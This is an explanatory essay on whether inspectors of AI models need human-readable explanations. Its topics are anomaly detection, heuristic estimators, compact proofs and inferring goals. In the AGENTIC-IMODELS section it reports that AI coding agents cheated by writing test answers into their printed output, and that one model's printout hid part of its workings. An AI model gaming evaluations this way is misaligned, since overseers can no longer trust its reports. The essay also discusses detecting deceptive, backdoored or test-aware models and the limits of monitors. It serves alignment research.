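| Reason that the diamond appears safe | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In set A, the first two reasons cover 99.9% of the cases, so they are plausibly good. They don't cover tampering, so the detector flags it. Without the guard, the other two reasons cover only 95.1% of the cases, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and the detector accepts a new case in which a guard stops a thief.

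In set B, the first reason covers 99.4% and is plausibly good by itself, so the detector flags the guard as well as the tampering. A smaller ε, such as 0.2%, would solve this if tampering really is that rare. But no choice of ε helps with a clever defence that never occurred in the training set. Christiano calls this a more severe problem, because people often want an AI so that it can find new solutions.

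Christiano's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is still in place, its presence causes both sensors to read normally, whether nobody came or a new defence worked. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading, so the diamond doesn't cause either one. A detector that traced both readings back to the point where their causes meet could accept the new defence and still flag the thief. He thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until ARC had worked out the details of explanations in general.

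### Explanations that no person needs to understand

All of this relies on a notion of explanation that nobody has yet defined. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to be able to prove, from the weights of a complicated model, that a diamond present now will probably still be there later. The explanation has to be weaker than a proof and open to revision.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose to build such explanations on mathematicians' informal rule of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related. They define a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value.

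Eric Neyman gives an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are unrelated, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but measuring each condition separately would take only about three million. If a new argument then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². The estimator also has to reject bad arguments, and Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts every intuitively valid use of the rule and no spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict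 its own errors, presumably because it could then have corrected them.

People don't have to read any of these arguments. Neyman expects networks to contain structures too complex for people to fully understand. He imagines an explanation in a formal language that an algorithm would use to calculate the answer. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. This approach is the most direct attempt so far to build what the argument for skipping human concepts calls for, because it needs neither natural language nor concepts that people share.

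People still have to choose the behaviour to explain, such as the diamond appearing on camera, and vouch for the training cases. This is much less demanding than labelling examples as deceptive or honest, but vouching for the cases may still be hard when an AI is capable enough to have fooled the person who checked them.

### Alice, Bob and other tests

The closest experiments use language models trained to be unreliable on cue. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models on twelve sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. According to EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, the models answered as accurately as they could for "Alice" but followed a fixed, unreliable method for "Bob", so their answers for "Bob" were sometimes right.

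Simple probes recovered the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model gave Bob's answer, and even on harder problems than the probes had trained on. Without labels showing which answers were Bob's, the anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 94% by detecting when the model was no longer working in its usual way.

Later results are more mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests a range of detectors on similar "quirky" models. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Its motivation is that models may act on cues their supervisors can't see, such as the invisible patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs.

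Bob is easy to detect in one respect. The researchers trained the models to switch between two ways of answering, so detectors had a definite switch to find. The sleeper agents had such a switch too. These detectors also didn't use the kind of explanation ARC wants, because nobody can yet produce one for a language model.

Christiano similarly recommended backdoors as a test because it is easy to tell whether a method works on them. TrojAI's teams had to decide whether a network contained a trojan before any attack had happened, which he expected to be very difficult. A detector that only has to recognise an attack as it arrives should have a radically easier job.

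### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since moved towards a narrower goal. Neyman describes a "matching sampling principle" about a network's average output over many inputs. It holds that for every type of network there is an estimator that, given the weights and a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as trying random inputs for the same computing time. The estimator has to reason from the network's structure. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it may not assume that the output is 1 on all the others. This matters for safety because an AI that behaves well whenever someone tests it would defeat any method that made such an assumption.

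By late 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believed they had an algorithm that matched sampling for a simple type of network with random weights, though they were still writing out the proof. They had made partial progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. Networks with random weights have no aims, so this is still a long way from reading a goal. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The researchers describe three of them in detail, and they fully understand the smallest but not the largest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports on estimating how often very rare outputs occur in transformers with one to four layers.

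In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) while researchers there study why models perform well at all. He says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

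In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, writes that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and he considers the gamble worthwhile.

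ARC now hopes to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, which requires someone to define a catastrophe. Anomaly detection was meant to avoid that human judgement. Neyman's example of a "catastrophe detector" is a group of language models that investigate whether an output is suspicious. Winer calls the broader problem of specifying what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda.

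### Whether a verdict is enough

A working anomaly detector would judge whether a model's behaviour is normal by comparing it with what the model did before. If an aim was already shaping the model's behaviour while people collected the trusted examples, that aim is part of the normal reason for everything the model does. For example, Marks's team trained a language model to please reward models. Adding chocolate to a recipe is normal for that model, so a detector built from its past answers would probably not flag it.

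Verdicts also need further checking. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it catches 99 deceptive ones and flags 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. To find the correct flags, a person or a machine needs to know something about why the model gave each answer. A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC measures how well it ranks answers and doesn't account for how common deceptive ones are.

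Detectors also face a limit that better engineering can't remove. On assumptions that most cryptographers accept, no efficient inspector can detect certain hidden behaviours, even if it can read every weight.

A developer can still use a verdict that comes without an explanation. Christiano suggests that when a detector flags a model, its operators could shut it down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. He adds that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown might be disastrous, or because people may be unable to judge the flagged case correctly. An AI deciding whether to make a lasting agreement with another AI probably can't shut the other one down or retrain it. If a detector reports that the other AI is behaving as usual, the first AI won't learn from this what the other wants or what it will do once the agreement stops serving its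 aims.

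## Whether a machine reader also needs a short explanation

To learn more than a detector's verdict, an inspector needs an explanation of the subject model. The reply to the argument for skipping human concepts is that any reader needs this explanation to be short. That is easy to accept for people, who can't remember billions of numbers. A machine can, so the reply works only if a machine needs a short explanation for some other reason.

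### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that understanding something consists of having a small representation of it and being able to generate the rest from that. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step. A logician remembers the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the steps from them.

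To measure length, Wilkenfeld borrows a method from statistics that adds two numbers together:

length of a general rule + length of the data once the rule is given.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described with only the rule and the starting digit. If ten digits break the pattern, the description also has to list those ten.

The obvious objection is that a zip file is also a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file generally helps anyone understand more than the original does. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help understanding, which leaves open which compressions those are. Wilkenfeld answers that his theory is about persons. A computer might store a proof efficiently by recording patterns in its symbols, but hardly anyone could remember a proof that way, so for people this isn't understanding. He accepts that this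 makes the theory depend on how human minds work.

A zip file also has a defect that would matter to any reader, human or machine. It takes up less space, but answering most questions about its contents still means unpacking the file and reading it. By contrast, someone who knows that the digits in a sequence alternate can name the millionth digit at once. *Compressing Graphs*, a later philosophy paper, adds structure to the compression theory by proposing that what we grasp when we understand something is a compressible graph. This combines compression with the idea that understanding involves seeing how the parts of a thing fit together.

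Wilkenfeld also gives a reason to compress that doesn't depend on limited memory. Suppose 22 measurements roughly follow a simple curve. A complicated enough formula will fit them more closely, but it will also fit the measurement errors, so it will predict new measurements less well. An inspector with a perfect record of a subject model's past choices would have the same problem, because it would have to separate the pattern from chance variation before it could predict the next choice.

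### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested how understanding a network affects the work of checking it. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model saw fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists in training. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all lists.

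The researchers wanted to prove that a given network's accuracy is at least some number b. Their proofs have two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Compressing the record wouldn't shorten a proof by this measure, because a checker would still have to go through the operations.

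The simplest proof runs the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy in about 141 trillion operations. Its author doesn't need to know anything about how the network works.

Shorter proofs use the mechanism, which the researchers worked out by examining the networks' parameters. Attention is the step in which a transformer decides how much information to take from each position in its input. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, whatever their order in the list, and then copy the number with the most weight. In the list 12, 50, 7, 47, the 50 gets about 40 times the weight of the 47, so the network outputs 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers.

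Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simple lists, it is also right on more complicated ones. For example, it is right on the list 3, 20, 50, 41 if it is right on every list that ends in 41, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 3 or 20. A proof therefore only has to consider three numbers at a time, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ = 262,144 instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and replace the table of attention scores with its one dominant pattern. When a proof ignores details in these ways, it has to assume that they hurt the network's accuracy as much as possible.

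| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cases grow with 64³ | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Cases grow with 64² | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cheaper check of attention | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The accuracy figures are averages over the 151 networks, and the researchers rounded the other figures to powers of two. They measure how much a proof leaves to brute-force checking by counting its "unexplained dimensions", the free quantities that someone would still have to look up in the network after accepting the proof's account of the mechanism. This measure doesn't take into account a human reader or how easy the account is to follow.

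Proofs that used more understanding of the networks were shorter, but they guaranteed lower accuracy. The choice of proof didn't change how accurate the networks actually were. A bound of 70% means that the proof couldn't rule out mistakes on the other 30% of lists, whether or not the network makes any.

Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the account of the mechanism more closely. Across all the proofs, the relation reverses, because those that rely most on the mechanism also ignore the most detail. Gross and colleagues explain that more compression will lose something, however well the network is understood, unless it happens to be perfectly compressible.

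They also trained networks on longer lists. With 20 numbers, running every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or more than ten billion billion years on a machine that did a billion billion operations per second. The proof based on 64³ cases took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is the best evidence here for the reply, because any reader, human or machine, would need the shortcut.

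### Errors with no pattern to exploit

The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices (grids of numbers). Its dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern loses very little. But multiplying the matrices to get the table takes time, so the researchers tried replacing each matrix with its own dominant pattern before multiplying.

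Each replacement leaves a small error. If nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the bound useless. As a rough comparison, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who doesn't know the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues could only find out how the errors combined by multiplying the matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

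Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, and they speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-interpretable description of why the errors don't build up from layer to layer. A machine reader has an advantage over a person because it can carry out the multiplication and keep the result, but doing so doesn't give it a short explanation. If the errors really have no pattern, a cleverer reader won't find one either, and must choose between doing the sums and accepting a weaker guarantee. They suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with one about the typical case, the kind ARC's heuristic estimators are meant to give.

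### Adding on a clock with 59 hours

The networks in that study lacked the layers of neurons that most transformers have, and these layers are harder to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer with one such layer of 512 neurons. Its task was to add two numbers as if on a 59-hour clock, so that 40 + 30 makes 11.

Earlier researchers had found that networks like this one place each number at an angle around a circle. For a frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59, the number a goes to the angle ka. The network then averages the points for a and b, giving a point at the angle k(a + b)/2 or at the opposite angle. To score the possible answers, the network needs the angle k(a + b), so the layer of neurons has to double the angle of the averaged point. The researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on all 59² =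 3,481 pairs of numbers.

Yip and colleagues found how the layer does it. The neurons together approximate the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one thin rectangle. If φ is a neuron's position along the horizontal axis and c is a possible answer, then the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The neurons apply a fixed operation, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To check the formula, let u = k(a + b)/2 + φ. ReLU keeps only the stretch where cos u is positive, from −π/2 to π/2. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of cos u · cos 2u over that stretch, which is 2/3. The result is largest when c is the correct answer, because k(a + b − c) is then a whole number of turns.

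The maximum error of a sum of rectangles depends on the rectangles' widths and the steepness of the curve. The widths come from the weights, and the steepness here is at most 2. The researchers could therefore calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair, in time proportional to the number of weights. They counted a limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a lenient standard. The interpretation also held for 150 other networks.

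In this case a concept from ordinary calculus compressed what had looked like 512 unrelated neurons. This supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise, but only modestly, because people chose an arithmetic problem that they already knew how to solve.

*Evaluating Explanations* recommends using such proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whoever found it. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A better explanation gives a higher minimum with less computation. An explanation that uses concepts no person has could in principle score well, as long as someone could turn it into a valid calculation.

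### Statistical models written for AI readers

So far, people have produced the explanations and a computer has checked them. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to produce explanations for machine readers. They worked with statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and age. Statisticians have long designed some of these models to be easy for people to read, and Singh and colleagues had AI coding agents design ones that would be easy for other AIs to read.

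The coding agent repeatedly rewrites a model's code to try to improve its accuracy on 65 datasets and its readability. To measure readability, the researchers have the fitted model print a text description of itself. A language model, usually GPT-4o, is given only that text and answers questions about the fitted model, such as what it predicts for a given input, which variable matters most, or what input would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of questions answered correctly. The agent worked with 43 of the 200 questions, and the researchers kept the other 157 to test the results.

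Before this work, the models that predicted best were hard to read. The most accurate existing model scored 17% on readability, while ordinary linear regression scored 69% but was much less accurate. HingeEBM, one of the new models, scored 71% and was almost as accurate as the best existing model.

Singh and colleagues also tested the new models in practical work by giving them to four AI data analysts. GPT-4o graded the analysts' reports on 13 datasets against analyses by human experts. The average grade rose by 73% for the weakest analyst and by 8% for the strongest. Pointing the analysts to existing packages of readable models made little difference, so the gain didn't come just from being told to use a package.

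What the models print makes their readability scores less reassuring. Some agents cheated by writing answers to the 43 questions into the printed text, which led to much lower scores on the other 157. HingeEBM has a different problem, which the fresh questions don't remove. It fits a fairly simple formula and adds a second model to correct it if enough error remains, but its printed text shows only a simplified version of the formula.

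In one of the researchers' examples, a variable's true effect is 1.5 times its value when the value is positive and 0.3 times when it is negative. The printed equation multiplies the value by about 1.54 in both cases. With the other variables at zero and this one at −2, a reader using the equation would predict about −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The part hidden from the reader corrects for this. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a simpler method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

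So HingeEBM can do well on both scores while the reader understands only part of the model that makes the predictions. This may not matter for many of the analysts' questions. An analyst who wants to know whether an applicant's gender affects a mortgage decision mostly needs the direction and rough size of the effect, which a simple equation gives. But someone checking the model for rare misbehaviour would need the hidden part most.

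Singh and colleagues didn't test the printed descriptions on people, and they say it is unclear how well their score reflects readability for humans. But the agents' successful designs limited the number of variables, used small decision trees and rounded the coefficients, as statisticians already do for human readers. Existing models with long printouts did worst. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 as the reader, one such model's score fell from 53% to 15%, partly because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text didn't contain the information, whereas GPT-4o had sometimes guessed correctly.

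The test favours the conclusion that machines and people need the same kind of explanation, because its reader was a language model that had learned from human writing and had to answer from a text. Questions that required adding up contributions from twelve variables had a pass rate of only 24%, though a simple program could do such sums without error. A machine inspector that can both read and run calculations would probably get much more out of a long description than the language model did.

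### How short is short enough

A computer can quickly check the 34-million-operation proof, but a person doing one operation per second would need more than a year. A person can keep in mind a simpler account of the mechanism, in which the network attends to larger numbers and copies them, but the proofs that rely most on that account guarantee far less than 95.3%. A reader that can handle the longer proof therefore gets a stronger guarantee, which fits the argument for skipping human concepts. Even so, the longer proof takes about four million times less work than running every list, so the machine is still relying on compression.

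A text of a given length can also be easier for one reader than for another. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Wilkenfeld cites an argument that systems of logic built on this symbol are more unified than the usual ones but much worse for understanding. He replies that most people rely on rote memory to use such a system. A computer would not have this difficulty.

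Wilkenfeld also notes that, by his measure of length, the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and there is enough data. This gives some hope for translating a machine's explanations, since people could define the machine's terms once and then use its short description. But the definitions might be too long for a person to learn, even if they are a small part of the total for a machine. None of these experiments shows whether that happens, because people devised the proofs and the AI agents printed the usual kinds of equations and tables. The experiments support the claim that an inspector needs compression, but they give no reason to think that the compressed description must be in English or in human concepts.

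An inspector can get a good estimate of how often the network is right by testing it on a thousand random lists, without understanding how it works. Gross and colleagues used a form of sampling to estimate accuracy on the longer lists. But if the network misbehaved on only one of the 16,777,216 lists, a thousand random tests would have about a 0.006% chance of finding it.

A compact proof wouldn't reliably reveal a hidden aim that only rarely affects what the network does. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might do anything, and the aim could easily affect only those. To rule it out, the inspector would need a proof that leaves no lists unaccounted for, and for these networks only the brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy.

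The proofs also start from a formal statement of the behaviour, here that the network should output the largest number. An inspector trying to discover an unknown goal doesn't have that statement. If it got a guess about the goal from somewhere else and could put it into a formal language, human or not, it could use such a proof to find out how much of the subject model's behaviour the guess accounts for.

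## Why knowing the whole computation does not fix the goal

An inspector that tests guesses about a goal may find that several explain everything the subject model does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this happens even when the inspector knows what the subject will do in every possible situation. They were considering an AI that learns what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to anything that makes choices.

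### One policy and many rewards

A policy is a complete rule of choice, which assigns an action to every situation the system could face. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the system values it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains the system's skill and also its biases and blind spots. If a system has policy π, its planner and reward function satisfy

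p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call any pair that satisfies this equation compatible with the policy. The inspector knows π and wants to find R.

Suppose a system chooses between an apple and a pear and always takes the apple. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Value of the apple | Value of the pear | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fruit with the highest value | 1 | 0 | Apple |
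| Take the fruit with the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Apple |
| Take the apple, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Apple |

The first system likes apples, the second dislikes them but reliably ends up with them, and the third doesn't care. Observing more choices won't help us tell them apart, because they make the same choice every time. Someone who wanted to please the system would need to know which it was, since an extra apple would please the first and annoy the second.

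Any policy is compatible with every reward function, because the planner might ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Guessing the wrong reward function can also lead to bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an agent that has no idea which reward it should pursue. Whatever the agent does, for some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

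Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless, such as doubling every value, which changes nothing about what a system prefers. Some can be resolved by testing. A drive in the mountains, where the shortest road may use more fuel, can show whether a routing program minimises distance or fuel, but only if the program is good at minimising something. A program that aimed to save fuel but made the right mistakes would also take the shortest road.

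### Why the simplest answer may be the wrong one

Most people would dismiss the second and third rows of the table as contrived. Scientists similarly prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the rule precise with Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language, so they assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as picking the largest of several numbers, take only short programs.

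They first show that contrived pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. The proof is short.

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add a few lines that apply p to R. The program now outputs the policy π.
3. Add a few more lines that turn π into a planner, written p_π, that always produces π whatever the reward, and pair it with a reward of zero everywhere.

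If the added lines have total length c, then

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The explanation that the system has no preferences is therefore at most c more complex than the simplest explanation of its behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Adding different lines gives another contrived pair, in which the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

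The second result is that simplicity can't distinguish a system that wants something from one that wants the reverse and always fails to get it. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

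They also conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. A reasonable account of a person would have to give the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and they may change their minds.

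This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that a reasonable account is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so we should compare the account with the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. If a brain runs something like values through something like a planner, the reasonable account might be that shortest program. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs have to generate the policy first. But the choice between the reasonable account and the contrived pairs would rest on a few extra symbols, and which account needs them could depend on the programming language.

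People mostly agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because of their subject matter, and argue that nobody could deduce them from observation alone. A machine inspector would need assumptions that serve the same purpose, even if it never used a human concept.

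### Two poker players with the same hand

The proof treats a planner only as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two programs that reach the same choices in different ways count as the same planner. An inspector that can read the weights has more information than this. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix about Alice playing poker against Bob.

Alice has a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and the two compare hands. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this situation, the reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites.

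Her code could settle the question, but only if its variables mean what their names suggest. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A programmer chose the name "chance of winning", but a neural network doesn't come with such labels. The inspector has to translate each internal quantity into terms the inspector already has, such as cards, money and winning.

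An inspector also has to decide which quantity counts as the reward. The sign of a stored number doesn't settle this, because a program can either store costs and pick the smallest or store values and pick the largest. An inspector who calls the number a cost because the program picks the smallest is assuming that the program is reasonably good at achieving its goal. This assumption is mild, but it is still the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

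### A network that plans

Researchers have found internal plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues introduced the networks' design in 2019. Before each move, a network runs through its three layers three times. The networks learn by trial and error, without being given a model of the game's rules to search through.

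In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of probe to look for a plan. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either could also predict "never". The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the picture of the board alone, and their combined predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network more time to compute.

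The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction of the first step to those at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For the player's own route, 90 to 99% of attempts succeeded, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34% for random directions of similar size. For a box's route, 56 to 81% succeeded, compared with 4 to 32%.

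So the network's moves depend partly on a plan, unlike those from a fixed list of responses. The experiment also gives at least a little evidence that the plan is distinct from its purpose, because the network still took its boxes to the targets after the researchers changed the route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of this kind stores its plan in a form they could read without probes. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each the shape of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move off that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, whereas erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%. They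 could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

They also worked out much of how the plan forms. Some weights detect boxes and targets by colour and start short path segments beside them. Others extend each segment one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it.

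An inspector could reasonably conclude from this that the network's goal is to get boxes onto targets. The network also represents walls, but paths end at them only incidentally, whereas the backward paths all start from targets. Still, the inspector would be assuming that the purpose of the paths is to reach what they lead to. The network's value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow, would be a less reliable place to look for the goal. The network outputs this estimate alongside its next move but doesn't use it to choose the move, so even a wildly wrong estimate wouldn't change what the network does in that position.

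Several goals also remain possible. The network might aim to fill targets, to finish the level, or to make the board look the way solved boards looked in training. These goals lead to the same moves in ordinary levels, but they would lead to different moves if a target were out of reach or a wall were painted to look like a target. A direct test would be to edit the channels that record where the targets are so that they mark an empty square, and see whether the network takes its boxes there.

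The researchers could find all this partly because they understood Sokoban. They used human concepts to choose what to probe for, and they could get the AI's goal from the rules of the game.

### Goals as good descriptions

If something always has to count as the reward, what makes one choice of reward better than another? The philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential answer is that we are justified in saying a thing has a goal when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He describes several strategies for prediction. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the thing is built. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs suggest will satisfy its desires.

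Dennett wrote "Real Patterns" (1991) partly to avoid the conclusion that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He holds that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For him, goals and beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour, so they don't depend on anyone noticing them. But he also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Both may predict it well but make different mistakes, and there may be no further fact about which of them has found the real beliefs and desires. On this account, compression is part of what makes a goal real, as well as a convenience for readers who can't check everything.

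Orseau, McGill and Legg turn the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer can describe a system as a device, by its responses ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating"), or as an agent, by what it optimises ("keep the room near the setting"). A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays go, is a clear case of an agent, because describing its responses takes a huge list of weights and describing its goal takes a few words.

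The observer starts with even odds and updates them according to how well each kind of description predicted the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability that the observer's agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the behaviour, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better description.

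| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to one balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes balloon halfway, agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloon halfway, agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle in the second row better than the goal of avoiding walls does. The last two rows describe the same movement, but an observer who considers that agents may change their minds will be almost certain that the triangle is an agent, while one who doesn't will conclude that it is a device. The observers could only consider the four balloons as goals, so they would also have been wrong about a triangle with a different goal.

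Orseau and colleagues say that whether a system is better described as an agent or a device depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can use each kind of description. If the observer ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that turns goals into actions. A powerful machine inspector might therefore find the two descriptions about equally good for a system that people could hardly describe without mentioning its goal.

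Behaviour alone can also mislead this kind of observer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that their network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level. The table lists running in circles as the standard case of device-like behaviour, but this pacing gives the network extra time to compute, and its internal plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

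### A score for how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a suspected goal helps to predict a system's choices. For a given goal, they consider agents of every level of competence, each of which behaves as randomly as that level allows. They take the one that best predicts the system and compare it with blind guessing:

score = average of ln(probability given to the action taken) − ln(1/n),

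where n is the number of possible actions.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, which is about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores zero for the goal of getting cheese.

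A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, so the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with simplicity. MacDermott and colleagues point out that they could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance, but this would assume that a system that keeps missing a goal isn't trying to reach it.

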